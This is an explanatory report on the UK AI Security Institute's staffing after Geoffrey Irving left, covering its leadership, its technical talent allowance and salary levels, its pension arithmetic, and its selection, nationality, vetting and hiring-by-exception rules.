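Irving came to think he had underestimated the research that could be done outside the labs. In *Reflections on AISI* he explains that when he left DeepMind, he thought he was setting technical safety work aside to advise policymakers. He assumed that most of the research he cared about belonged in labs, because they had the largest models and the deepest access to them. He now calls this "a bad take". Some work does go most smoothly inside a company, such as experiments that need reinforcement learning (training by reward) at full scale or complete access to the internals of the newest models.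 But researchers in labs drift towards the work that labs do best and then come to see it as the work that matters. Irving adds that culture and groupthink also narrow the range of strategies the companies explore.

This argument should appeal to researchers who don't care about policy, because it promises them neglected problems to work on. It also applies to independent research in general, including the work Irving planned to do next. He wrote the essay to announce that he was leaving AISI, for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and found a non-profit for alignment research. He would stay on as an adviser.

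At first he spent about 80% of his advisory effort on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe in a particular setting, and the rest on broader advice, such as on the statistics of evaluations. By the end he spent 20% on alignment and 80% across most of AISI's research teams. A specialist who takes a senior post there will probably become something of a generalist.

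*Reflections on AISI* is undated, but Irving mentions the reception of the Mythos results, which AISI first published in spring 2026. By November the careers page listed him as "Former Chief Scientist", so his full-time service lasted between two years and a little over two and a half. Both essays are in part recruitment pitches, and the second ends with an appeal to experienced researchers to "come and do my job". He had some reason to be generous to an institute he would go on advising. But he also admits he was wrong about something that mattered to his original decision, which suggests he was being candid.

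### Successors and managers

Irving was still looking for a successor when he announced his departure and offered to talk to anyone interested in the job. It is unclear whether AISI has since filled his post or Gal's.

The people who ran the institute came from government. Ollie Ilott left in autumn 2025 to become interim director general for AI at DSIT, and Beaumont, who had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, took over. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026 and Henry de Zoete became director. De Zoete had founded a technology company, but he had also advised the government on AI for years and helped set up AISI.

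In an earlier job as deputy director of the Research Unit, Nate Burnikell set research strategy and led the technical research and evaluation teams, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. He was a career official, and for some of that time AISI also had a Chief Scientist and at least one Research Director. Civil servants seem to have managed the organisation while the scientists advised on the research and did some of it. If so, this removed one obstacle to hiring people like Irving, who did not have to learn how to run part of a government department. It also meant that AISI could lose a famous scientist without losing the person who managed the teams.

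### Whether well-known researchers attract others

Hogarth was convinced that senior researchers attract others. In his February 2024 report he recalled a conversation from July 2023, when he and Rajkumar were trying to hire the first team. A potential recruit granted that they could hire some able researchers but doubted that they would "ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving". Seven months later Hogarth announced Irving's appointment. In the same report he named Summerfield, Irving, Leung and Gal, and invited any researcher who would love to work with such people to apply.

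The story is good evidence that researchers judge an employer by who already works there, but it doesn't show that Irving's appointment brought anyone in, because Hogarth does not say whether the doubter joined, either in July or after the news about Irving. The headcounts are also inconclusive. The team grew by nine researchers in the three or four months before the announcement and by eight or more in the three and a half months after it, reaching "over 30" on 20 May, so growth did not noticeably speed up that spring. But a hiring process that takes months could easily have delayed any effect until later in the year, and a headcount would not show whether Irving's name drew better applicants for the same number of jobs.

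Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red-teaming group, is a doctoral student of Gal's at Oxford, according to *Xander Davies*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. His group attacks the safeguards on frontier models to find their weaknesses. A professor who keeps his university post also keeps his students, and some of them may follow him into government. It is unclear from the profile whether Davies knew Gal before he joined AISI, so his job there may instead have led him to study under Gal.

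Few recruits have explained why they joined, and those who have do not mention famous colleagues as a reason. Gal's contribution to the careers page is about being "at the centre of the action". Irving warmly praises the people at AISI, but as something he found after he arrived. He said he joined because so few senior researchers worked near policy, which is close to the opposite of Hogarth's theory. An institute already full of eminent scientists would have attracted someone of his standing less.

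Hogarth's theory is more plausible for people early in their careers, who have most to gain from a good supervisor. Irving made the same distinction when he left, telling junior researchers that they would have "world-class research leaders" as mentors and senior ones that his job was vacant. AISI probably needed different pitches for the two groups, with senior appointments forming part of its offer to junior staff. Losing a senior researcher would therefore also make it harder to recruit junior ones.

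By November 2026, three of the four people Hogarth named to applicants in February 2024, Gal, Irving and Leung, had stepped down from their main roles at AISI. The careers page still carried the endorsements from Irving and Gal, with "Former" before each title. It also advertised the chance to work with "the Prime Minister's AI Advisor", a post Leung had given up at the end of September.

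## The pay package: base salary and technical talent allowance

AISI pays its technical staff a base salary, close to what an ordinary official of similar seniority earns, plus a technical talent allowance that brings the total up to the figure AISI has advertised. In 2025 a researcher at Level 7, the highest of five levels, had a base salary of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230, for a total of £145,000.

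The AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, says that these are civil service terms and that staff can spend the allowance as they like. They receive it with the rest of their monthly pay. Some adverts call the total "take-home salary", though it is the amount before tax. For recruits, the split between salary and allowance mainly affects their pension. It also lets the government pay a researcher £145,000 without raising the salary of anyone else on the same grade.

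### The advertised levels

AISI used the same salary table throughout 2025, for example in its *Research Scientist* advert, and was still using those figures in spring 2026. It had revised the table by July 2026, when applications closed for its *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* post.

| Level | Total pay | Base, 2025 to spring 2026 | Allowance, 2025 to spring 2026 | Base, from July 2026 | Allowance, from July 2026 |
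|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £29,280–£39,280 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

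When it opened in November 2023, the institute offered between £85,000 and £135,000 in its first adverts, according to the technology news site The Stack. This is the present range from Level 4 to Level 6. Level 3 had appeared by the second half of 2024, when DSIT's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024) advertised contracts of 18 to 24 months at £65,000 to £135,000, the range from Level 3 to Level 6. A copy of another advert on the job site Jobijoba shows that Level 7 existed by April 2025, so AISI probably raised its ceiling to £145,000 between mid-2024 and April 2025.

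Maximum pay has not changed since. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed on 30 September 2026, still offered up to £145,000, and pay for Levels 4 to 6 was the same as in the first adverts almost three years earlier. Prices rose over that period, so the same pay was worth less.

In its revised pay table, AISI raised the base by 8.5% at Levels 6 and 7 and by 11.6% at Level 3, but cut the allowance by the same number of pounds, so total pay did not change. Two AI Safety Institute adverts from spring 2024 both offered a total of up to £135,000, which also suggests that AISI decides the total first. One offered a base of up to £68,770 with an allowance of up to £66,230, and the other offered a single base of £54,710 with an allowance of up to £80,290. Because the allowance makes up the difference between the base and the total, an ordinary civil service pay award need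 not increase a researcher's total pay. These are offers to new recruits, though, and AISI may have given existing staff increases that its adverts would not show.

### Why the posts sit outside the standard technical pay scheme

AISI advertises its technical roles as outside the DDaT pay framework, the government's standard scheme for technical specialists, on the grounds that they require "in depth technical expertise in frontier AI safety, robustness and advanced AI architectures". This is reasonable for many of the jobs, because a list of skills written for software developers and data scientists would be a poor fit for a researcher who invents new attacks on language models.

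AISI uses the same sentence in adverts for jobs it suits less well. The *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, who would plan projects and remove obstacles for researchers, did not need to be a machine learning researcher. For the security engineering job, AISI might consider a practical understanding of AI risks but did not require it. Both posts were on the full scale up to £145,000. The sentence is probably standard text that recruiters copy into every technical advert.

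The framework would probably have paid too little, which is a simpler reason for leaving it. In 2022, the median salary for Grade 6 digital staff in the best-paying department was £73,500. A year later, AISI was advertising pay of up to £135,000.

### Who approved the allowance

DSIT does not appear to have published the decision that created the allowance, and the adverts do not name anyone who approved it. The general rules suggest that the Cabinet Office and the Treasury did. A department that wants to exceed the central limits on its pay costs can make a business case for "pay flexibility", which the Cabinet Office and the Treasury decide together, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service pay remit guidance 2025 to 2026*. That edition is later than the allowance, but the two departments probably had the same role in 2023.

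Any approval most likely came between June and November 2023, while Hogarth was assembling the first team. The November 2023 adverts already had the £85,000 to £135,000 range, which no ordinary scale for those grades would have allowed, and the split between base salary and allowance was visible by the following spring. It is also possible that DSIT approved the allowance itself, treating a few dozen short contracts as a cost it could absorb within its limits.

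The Civil Service Commission gave AISI special permission for its hiring process, not its salaries. In January 2026 the Commission published an account of its work with the institute, in which Jade Leung credited the Commission's guidance on hiring with helping AISI "to compete successfully" for sought-after specialists.

If the Cabinet Office and the Treasury agreed to the allowance, AISI had permission to bend the pay rules. The allowance was a settled part of its public job adverts for three years, which would be hard to sustain without someone's authorisation.

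### The £145,000 ceiling and the Treasury

HM Treasury's *Senior Pay Guidance 2023* (2023) required the Chief Secretary to the Treasury to approve new appointments paid £150,000 or more. Level 7 pay is £5,000 below that threshold, which looks deliberate because it let AISI hire at every level without sending individual cases to a minister.

The Treasury threshold does not explain why the ceiling is still £145,000. *Treasury hikes threshold for when new salaries require senior minister's approval* (Markson, 2025) reported that the Treasury raised the threshold to £174,000 in July 2025. AISI could then have added up to £29,000 to Level 7 without crossing it, but more than a year later it had added nothing. The threshold was also never a strict limit. HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025) states that the controls "do not cap remuneration packages" and that the Treasury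 scrutinises a salary more closely the further it is above the threshold.

The Civil Service Commission's 20% margin above the advertised salary would also have allowed a higher offer, up to £174,000 for Level 7.

Two explanations remain for why the ceiling did not change. Whoever approved the allowance may have fixed the maximum as a condition, so that AISI would have to make a new case to raise it. Or officials may have been reluctant to let researchers earn more than the people in charge of them. In February 2026 DSIT was offering up to £174,000 for a director general responsible for AI (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*). The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* advert that June listed a salary of £100,000 to £162,500. Level 7 pay already overlaps with the director's range, and if its maximum had risen to £174,000, it would have exceeded the director's maximum.

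The government set that reluctance aside for one post. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advert offered £230,000 to £240,000 for someone to lead the institute's science. This was at least £56,000 above the threshold. It also exceeded the £220,000 maximum that the pay review body had recommended for permanent secretaries, according to the Cabinet Office's *SCS pay 2025 Practitioner Guide* (2025).

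The Chief Secretary may have approved this salary personally. But DSIT may have been able to decide for itself, because the Treasury had loosened its controls again in November 2025, according to Civil Service World's *Departments get greater freedom to raise senior salaries without ministerial approval* (2025). Either way, the government was prepared to pay far more than £145,000 for a scientist when it thought the post important enough. AISI's published scale has no technical salary in the £85,000 gap between Level 7 and the Chief Research Officer.

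### What the pension is worth

AISI advertises an employer pension contribution of 28.97%, a much higher rate than most private employers pay. The rate applies only to the base salary. For a Level 7 researcher in 2025 the sum was:

- 28.97% of the £68,770 base, which is £19,923 a year
- 28.97% of the whole £145,000, had the allowance counted, which would be £42,007 a year

The allowance therefore cost the researcher £22,084 a year in employer contributions compared with an official on a plain salary of £145,000. The 2026 revision raised the base to £74,605, which increased the employer contribution by £1,690 to £21,613, or about 15% of total pay. The contribution is the only part of the package that improved at Level 7.

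Some adverts from spring 2026 give a different impression. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI* advert lists a starting salary of £85,000, "alongside" which DSIT contributes £24,624 to the employee's pension. Its *Cyber Security Researcher, AISI* advert lists the same contribution. That is 28.97% of the full £85,000, although £42,505 of that salary was allowance. At the same rate, the contribution on the base salary alone would be £12,311, half as much.

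The lower figure is almost certainly right, because AISI states the rule on its careers page and in the adverts it writes for its own recruitment site. The higher figure comes from a sentence that also appears in government adverts for posts without an allowance, always giving 28.97% of the lowest advertised salary. The calculation is correct for those posts because the whole salary is base, but nobody seems to have adjusted it for a salary that is half allowance. An applicant who relied on it would have overestimated the Level 4 package by more than £12,000 a year.

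The loss probably matters less to AISI's recruits than one would expect from its size. The main civil service scheme is a defined benefit pension, which promises a retirement income based on pay and length of service. The employer's contribution does not go into a personal pot that the researcher can take to the next job. Someone who plans to stay two years will earn only a small pension either way and is likely to care more about monthly pay. The pension is a much larger part of the reward for an official who intends to make a career in government.

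### Comparison with other employers

The technical talent allowance gives some AISI staff much higher total pay than colleagues with similar base salaries. In March 2026, AISI's *Strategy Lead* advert listed a salary of £54,415 for a policy post. A Level 5 researcher then had a base salary of £55,805, only £1,390 more, but total pay of at least £105,000.

| Post advertised in 2026 | Employer | Salary |
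|---|---|---|
| Pay and Reward Lead | AISI | £44,620 |
| Strategy Lead | AISI | £54,415 |
| Head of Finance and Business Services | AISI | £69,675–£82,860 |
| Deputy Director, Talent and Operations | AISI | £81,000–£117,800 |
| Director | AISI | £100,000–£162,500 |
| Technical staff, Levels 3 to 7 | AISI | £65,000–£145,000 |
| Chief Research Officer | AISI | £230,000–£240,000 |
| Distinguished Scientist | Alan Turing Institute | £96,000–£115,000 |

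The person appointed as the AI Security Institute's *Head of Finance and Business Services AISI* would run the finance and grants teams. New entrants normally start at the bottom of the range, £69,675, which is less than the Level 7 allowance alone. Even at the top of the range, the post pays less than Level 4. A new entrant would earn £15,325 less than a researcher starting at Level 4, but the gap shrinks to about £8,900 when pension contributions are included, because the head of finance gets them on the whole salary.

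The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, is probably the closest public-interest employer for a researcher who doesn't want to work for the AI labs. In October 2026 its *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling* advert offered £96,000 to £115,000 for someone with an internationally recognised record to direct its research on building language models. AISI pays that much at Level 5, two levels below its top. The gap seems similar for less senior posts. Two-year posts that the institute and its recruiters advertised in June 2026 paid £45,505 to £51,465 and £70,179 to £85,000, while AISI's lowest technical level starts at £65,000. However, the Distinguished Scientist post is permanent, whereas AISI's early technical contracts ran for two years at most.

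Evidence on what frontier labs pay is much rougher. The Stack noted in 2023 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had left pay out of their recent adverts, and instead cited a 2018 newspaper report that OpenAI was paying researchers more than $1 million. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026), the best recent account, reported that many of AISI's staff had walked away from "multimillion-dollar pay packages" at AI companies. It gave no individual figures and did not specify whether the jobs were in London or the United States, where salaries are generally higher.

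It is also unclear whether those sums are annual, because labs pay much of their reward in shares that employees receive over several years. If a $2 million package is one year's pay, it is about ten times AISI's ceiling, which the newspaper converts to $195,000. If it is spread over four years, it is $500,000 a year, or about two and a half times the ceiling. Over two years at AISI, the researcher would give up between about $610,000 and $3.6 million before tax. Even the lower amount is a large sacrifice, though a well-paid person might make it for a cause. Few people could give up the higher amount unless they had already earned a good deal.

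### Whether a mission can make up the difference

Government cannot match the labs' pay. The case for recruiting on these salaries is that some researchers will accept less to do work a lab cannot offer, such as advising ministers directly and testing models from several competing companies without having a product to sell. AISI also needs only about a hundred researchers, so it can succeed even if most of the field would never consider the job.

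A lab hiring thousands of engineers could not rely on idealism to recruit them, but an institute with 100 technical staff may be able to, provided enough of the idealists are also very good at the work.

There is good evidence that some people do choose this way. The New York Times reported that Xander Davies, the 25-year-old head of AISI's red team, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after Harvard. Other staff called their time there a government "tour of duty". AISI also grew from 23 technical researchers in February 2024 to more than 100 technical staff by June 2026 while its salary scale hardly changed, which is hard to explain if the pay was simply too low.

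But these stories cover only people who accepted AISI's offer, not researchers who turned it down or who looked at the salary and never applied. The share of offers accepted at each level would be a much better test, particularly if AISI compared candidates who had a lab offer with those who did not. AISI must have those figures but does not appear to have published them.

Some of the senior examples are also weaker evidence than they seem. The New York Times gave £145,000 as the limit for staff "other than senior leaders", so Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung may have been paid more. Neither has said publicly what they gave up.

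The same newspaper reported that recruiting is a challenge, and AISI's managers seem to have agreed. In mid-2026 the institute advertised for an *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* to work on the technical allowance, retention and "non-standard reward approaches", which it called top priorities for its director and chief technical officer. This suggests that managers did not think the mission alone was enough to attract and keep staff.

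The allowance is evidence on the same point, because the government roughly doubled the Grade 7 base salary rather than relying on public spirit alone. AISI can often pay more than a university, a non-profit or the Alan Turing Institute, so it needs the mission mainly to compete with the labs. The appeal to mission is most convincing for someone a few years out of a doctorate, for whom £85,000 or £105,000 is a comfortable salary and a spell in government may improve later prospects. It is weaker for a senior researcher, whose lab pay may be several times higher and who would join at the top of AISI's pay scale.

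"Tour of duty" also implies leaving afterwards. Someone who believes in the mission may give up lab pay for two years but not for ten, so a salary scale that is high enough to recruit researchers could still be too low to keep them.

### Unequal pay, cost and the top of the scale

The most obvious complaint about the allowance is that colleagues in the same building earn very different amounts. In 2023 guidance, the Treasury told departments to make senior pay "consistent across grades to ensure fairness" and to consider its effect on the rest of the public sector. Departments had to show they had considered this when they applied to the Chief Secretary. AISI's technical salaries were just under £150,000, so nobody had to make that case for them individually.

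Defenders of the allowance can answer that finance and policy staff are paid what they would earn elsewhere in the civil service, while researchers could earn several times as much outside it. Putting both groups on one scale would mean either a large pay rise for people AISI can already recruit or a pay cut that would drive researchers away. This argument is convincing when comparing a finance manager with a machine learning researcher, but less so for roles near the boundary between the two groups. A technical programme manager gets the allowance and a strategy lead does not, although both spend much of their time turning researchers' work into something the government can use.

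The boundary also applies to AISI's leadership. AISI described its Director and Chief Research Officer as "equal co-leaders" in June 2026 but offered one of them at least £67,500 more than the other could earn. The official it wanted to hire to work on the technical allowance would be paid £44,620 and would not receive the allowance.

The cost to taxpayers is a weaker objection. If 100 technical staff all received the Level 7 allowance, it would cost about £7 million a year, and most are at lower levels. The New York Times put AISI's government backing at £360 million, which presumably covers several years. Five years of allowances at the maximum rate would cost about a tenth of that. In May 2024 the Commons science committee praised an "impressive and growing" team and urged the next government to keep empowering the institute to recruit the staff it needed, Research Professional News reported.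 A cheaper team would be poor value if it could not test the newest models, and whether the money is well spent depends mostly on what the researchers find and how long they stay.

The complaint that AISI still pays too little is the hardest to answer, because a modest rise would achieve little at senior levels. Lifting Level 7 to £174,000 would add about $39,000 to an offer that may be $305,000 a year short of a lab's. It might keep some people who are thinking of leaving after a year or two, and it would probably make more difference at Levels 5 and 6, where lab offers are smaller.

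A bonus could raise a researcher's pay modestly. Since July 2025, departments have needed the Chief Secretary's approval only for performance bonuses above £25,000, up from £17,500. A Level 7 researcher who received a £25,000 bonus would earn £170,000 that year, still below the approval threshold for salaries. AISI's adverts do not mention bonuses for technical staff.

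## The selection process: applications, tests, interviews and security checks

Researchers apply to the AI Security Institute (AISI) with a CV and a short written statement. For technical roles, AISI's *Careers* page then lists one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, followed by two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leadership. AISI adjusts the sequence for each role and candidate. An ordinary government department would probably ask applicants for several 250-word examples of their past behaviour before assessing their code.

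### From CV to offer

AISI set out the stages most fully in the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* advert, which closed on 6 September 2026:

1. The applicant sends a CV and answers some short questions.
2. A recruiter or team member talks to her briefly about her skills, motivation and fit.
3. She does a take-home exercise in her own subject.
4. She discusses the exercise with one of AISI's specialists.
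5. She has a behavioural interview about communication, judgement and working in a team.
6. She talks to senior leaders for 30 minutes.

For a red team post that closed later that month, the AI Security Institute planned a separate research interview and conversations with non-technical staff. It told candidates they might not go through every stage.

AISI does not publish how long its selection process takes. According to the Civil Service Commission, AI companies normally take a week from application to a new employee's first day, and AISI could hardly fit six stages into that time. At one stage a week, AISI would need about five weeks to reach a decision, which is within the usual range for other departments. AISI's advantage is that it reviewed applications for the biology post as they arrived, so early applicants did not have to wait for the closing date.

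Some of that advantage probably disappears after the offer. Applicants use Greenhouse, a commercial recruitment system, but according to the AI Security Institute's *AISI Research Unit Application Privacy Notice* (2024), successful candidates accept their offers through Civil Service Jobs, where DSIT handled the remaining procedures at the time. A candidate who has moved quickly through the interviews therefore joins much the same queue for pre-employment checks as any other new official.

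Reviewing applications as they arrive also makes it hard to follow the rule that a department must offer a post to the best candidate, because a panel that makes an offer in the third week cannot know whether someone better will apply in the fifth. AISI could avoid the problem by having enough vacancies to hire everyone who meets its standard, or by appointing someone without open competition.

AISI settles pay late in the process. It has often advertised one job at several levels, with a "talent partner" to guide each applicant and explain how the institute matches experience to a level. Someone applying for a post at Levels 3 to 7 might not know whether she will be offered £65,000 or £145,000. Because the advert gives the whole range, AISI can choose any of these levels after the interviews. This is convenient for both sides, but AISI does not publish the benchmarks it uses to match experience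 to a level, so a candidate cannot easily check whether hers is fair.

### What the tests measure

The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not publish its exercises, but its selection criteria give a good idea of what they cover. A 2025 advert for research scientists listed 14 criteria. Eight were technical: choosing research problems, research engineering, efficient coding, Python, and knowledge of model architecture, model training, evaluations and AI safety research. The other six were general skills such as writing, teamwork and learning from coaching.

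The requirements for software engineers are different. Only three of the eight required areas in the AI Security Institute's *Software Engineer* advert (2026) concern code, and none requires knowledge of AI models. An engineer from a bank or a games company could meet them all, so the Institute can recruit from well beyond the frontier labs.

For the biology post, AISI wanted the take-home exercise to test subject expertise and judgement "in context". The job involves working out whether a biological model's results on a computer would hold up in a laboratory, so the exercise may well ask candidates to design or criticise an experiment. The interview afterwards is a useful check, because candidates could have an AI model do much of the exercise but would find it harder to defend choices they did not understand. AISI's published rule on using AI in applications mainly covers truthful examples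 and plagiarism, and does not specify what help candidates may use in a coding test.

### Behaviours and fixed answers

Civil Service Careers' *A guide to Civil Service Success Profiles* explains that most civil service applicants have to show behaviours, and that the expected standard depends on the grade. Candidates commonly describe a situation, the task they faced, the action they took and the result (the STAR format), and assessors typically mark each answer from 1 to 7.

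Under this approach, all candidates answer the same question against the same definition, and a panel can justify its marks if someone complains. But it favours people who have learned the format, and a well-told story about teamwork reveals little about whether a researcher can find the flaw in an evaluation. Markson reported that the Institute for Government, a think tank, wanted a system that tested applicants' skills more robustly. The think tank has also criticised the current approach for discouraging outsiders from applying, according to PoliticsHome.

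Departments choose which elements of Success Profiles to test, so AISI could drop scored behaviours for technical staff without an exemption. In its spring 2026 advert, *Research Engineer, AISI*, it chose experience and technical skills. It chose the same elements in its *Technical Programme Manager, AISI* advert, although that job is largely about leading and coordinating people. AISI wrote the leadership requirements as experience that candidates had to demonstrate, instead of using the civil service's standard behaviours.

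Both adverts introduced the criteria with "In accordance with the Civil Service Commission rules" and stated that the list was complete, so a panel should not reject someone for lacking a doctorate if the list does not include one. AISI's recruiters sifted applications against the essential criteria, and the institute kept the usual reserve list and applicants' right to complain to the Commission. It therefore kept the legal rule and changed only the method of assessment, as any department could.

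AISI's behavioural interview covers communication and teamwork, but the name does not necessarily mean that interviewers score candidates against the civil service's defined behaviours.

In its earlier *Cyber Security researcher* advert, AISI stated that it recruited on merit through fair and open competition. In summer 2026 it left out that sentence and the reference to the Commission's rules from several adverts on its own recruitment site, and told red team applicants to treat the listed experience as examples. Its *Workstream Lead* advert, on a public sector jobs site in August, still referred to the rules. AISI may have been running full competitions through Civil Service Jobs and using its own site for appointments by exception, or it may simply have shortened its standard text, so the missing sentence does not prove that those posts were exempt from open competition.

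For policy and operations jobs, applicants send a CV and have two to four interviews, sometimes with a presentation or a take-home task. AISI says these interviews follow civil service requirements but that candidates need not use the STAR format. These jobs also follow the ordinary civil service grades more closely. For example, the *Delivery Manager- AI & Future of Work Unit* advert was for a Grade 7 post at £54,415 to £64,995, and AISI expected new entrants to start at the bottom of the range.

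Behaviours probably still count for more in this kind of recruitment. One anonymous candidate on Glassdoor's *AI Security Institute Interview Questions*, apparently for an operations or finance job, described three rounds of interviews. The candidate said the first two rounds had mostly behavioural questions, very few questions were about their current experience, and the only feedback was a mark from 1 to 7. A single anonymous review is weak evidence, but the questions and the scale resemble the standard civil service method.

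### Nationality and visas

AISI tells technical applicants on its careers page that it "can hire almost all nationalities and sponsor visas". Non-technical applicants must meet the civil service nationality rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship, settled status or indefinite leave to remain.

The nationality rules rest on old statutes that bar "aliens" from civil posts under the Crown. The Cabinet Office's *Annex A* (2023) defines an alien as anyone who is not a British, Commonwealth or Irish citizen or a British protected person. Canadian researchers are therefore eligible for most civil service posts, but Americans are not.

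The *Aliens’ Employment Act 1955* (1955) provides exceptions. Some Europeans with rights dating from before the end of free movement can take most posts. For anyone else, a minister can issue a certificate in one of two forms:

- A certificate for a named person requires either that no suitably qualified British person is available or that the candidate has exceptional qualifications or experience.
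- A certificate for a type of work requires that suitably qualified British people are not readily available, or not available in sufficient numbers.

A certificate lasts up to five years, and the minister can issue another when it expires. AISI could make a good case under either heading for a researcher with frontier lab experience. It most likely relies on these certificates to hire Americans, although it does not explain the legal basis in its adverts. The government must give Parliament a list of certificates every year, so there should be a public record of any that AISI has used.

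A certificate removes the bar on employment, but a foreign recruit may also need a visa. Ordinary departments sponsor visas too. In March 2026 the Cabinet Office had 39 civil servants on Skilled Worker visas. Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2026) reproduces a ministerial answer listing their countries of origin as Australia, India, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria and Pakistan. All six are in the Commonwealth, so their citizens don't need a certificate. AISI's offer is unusual because it includes people the nationality rules would normally exclude.

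AISI's adverts have not always matched its careers page. In spring 2026 it advertised for research engineers with the standard nationality rules and no visa sponsorship, so an American reading the advert would have thought she could not apply, even though the careers page implied that she could. DSIT may have added its usual conditions without adapting them, or AISI may have intended these competitions for people who already had the right to work in Britain.

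Posts in the intelligence agencies are reserved for UK nationals, and ministers can reserve others that involve intelligence or sensitive security information. In a 2025 advert for a chemical and biological research post, the AI Security Institute warned that it could accept only people able to meet the criteria for Developed Vetting, which it said were "largely restricted to UK nationals". The 2026 biology post also required Developed Vetting, but its advert included the usual invitation to applicants of all nationalities. The application form asked whether candidates were citizens of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. AISI may have become more willing to consider people from allied countries for this work.

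### Security checks and starting dates

Oppong-Asare (2025), a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament that every new civil servant must pass the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), a set of basic pre-employment checks. AISI requires BPSS and a criminal record check before appointment, and strongly prefers candidates who are eligible for a Counter-Terrorist Check. Some posts need a higher clearance.

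| Check | Who needs it | UK residence AISI asks for | Before starting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSS | Everyone | None stated | Yes |
| Counter-Terrorist Check | Depends on the post; eligibility strongly preferred | Usually 2 years or more | Depends on the post |
| Security Check | Some posts | 2 years or more on the careers page; normally 5 in 2026 adverts | Apparently yes |
| Developed Vetting | The most sensitive posts | About 10 years | Apparently not always |

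AISI gives two different figures for the UK residence needed for Security Check clearance. Its careers page says that candidates usually need at least two years' recent residence, but it told applicants for its 2026 security engineering post that they should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. Perhaps five years is the normal expectation and two is the minimum that vetting officers will usually accept. A researcher who has lived in the UK for three years should ask before ruling herself out.

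The residence requirement limits hiring from abroad more than the nationality rules do. For a post that needs only BPSS, AISI could hire an American who has never lived in Britain, once she had a certificate and a visa. For a post that needs Security Check clearance, she would first have to live in Britain for at least two years, by which time a 24-month contract would have ended. A British researcher who had spent the past five years at a lab in San Francisco could have similar trouble, while a French researcher with settled status and six years in London would meet the residence requirement.

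Whether someone can start work before clearance depends on the level. AISI made appointment to the biology and security engineering posts conditional on completing the Security Check, which suggests that recruits must complete it before they start. AISI sponsors the application, so candidates don't need an existing clearance. The check would delay a start by about two months at the average pace the National Audit Office found.

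Developed Vetting seems to come after a recruit starts work. In the 2025 chemical and biological advert, AISI wrote that the job would require higher clearances "once in post". For the 2026 biology post, it made continued employment conditional on obtaining them. A recruit may be able to start less sensitive work while vetting officers investigate her background. If vetting began on her first day and took the average time, she would lack full clearance for almost a quarter of a two-year contract.

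### Minimum commitment

When AISI was new, it asked research engineers to commit to at least six months. By 2025 it was asking cyber security researchers for at least 24 months, still at four days a week or more. The longer period makes sense if hiring and vetting take months, because a researcher who left after six might only just have received clearance. The Civil Service Commission approved some of AISI's temporary appointments for 24 months, according to its *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025), so for many recruits the minimum commitment may have been the whole contract.

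AISI's adverts do not mention a penalty for leaving early, and an employee can normally resign with notice, so the minimum period is probably a statement of what AISI expects. The 2026 biology post had no minimum period, but AISI asked for nine working days a fortnight. That leaves a professor half a day a week for a university job, so an arrangement like the Taskforce's with Yarin Gal would now need different terms, such as a secondment or a consulting contract.

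## Hiring without open competition: the agreement with the Civil Service Commission

AISI gives some of its technical staff 24-month contracts because it appoints them by exception, without the competition that the 2010 Act normally requires. Since 2024 the Civil Service Commission has given AISI advance permission to do this for a set number of well-paid posts. The Commission published its own account of the arrangement in January 2026. By then it had offered the same kind of permission to other organisations.

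### Section 12 and the usual route

Section 12 of the Act lets the Commission, not departments, exempt appointments from fair and open competition. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions*, an exemption must either meet the needs of the civil service or allow the civil service to join an employment initiative that the government has asked major employers to support, such as a scheme for veterans or care leavers. A machine learning researcher can qualify only through "the needs of the civil service". That phrase could cover almost any vacancy, so the practical limits are in the Commission's Recruitment Principles.

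The Principles contain ten exceptions, four of which matter for AISI:

- Exception 1 covers temporary appointments.
- Exception 3 covers secondments.
- Exception 4 covers people with highly specialist skills.
- Exception 10 lets a department make someone permanent who joined under Exception 1 or under an employment scheme.

Appointments by exception are fairly common. The annual report of the Civil Service Commission (2025) counts 4,498 in the year to March 2025, about 7% of all recruits, and nearly all of them were below director level. Departments approve most of these themselves, and the Commission audits a sample later. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions Forms* lists four cases in which a department must ask first:

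1. The post is at Senior Civil Service Pay Band 2 (director level) or above, or the salary is at least the minimum for that band, whatever the grade.
2. The department wants to extend or vary an appointment that the Commission approved at that level.
3. The same person has already had an appointment by exception in the past 12 months.
4. The appointment, or a series of them, would last more than two years.

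The salary rule was the one that affected AISI. The UK government's *SCS pay 2024 Practitioner Guide* (2024) set the Pay Band 2 minimum at £98,000 from April 2024. DSIT could therefore appoint a researcher at AISI's Level 3 or 4, on a total of £65,000 to £95,000, for up to two years without outside approval. For anyone at Level 5 or above, on £105,000 or more, it needed the Commission's approval. The Commission applies the threshold to the full-time rate, so a Level 5 researcher who worked four days a week and earned £84,000 would still have been above it. The minimum was due to rise to £105,000 in 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Promotion avoidance, pay tourism and AI-generated applications*. Level 5 starts at that figure, so the threshold would still fall between Levels 4 and 5.

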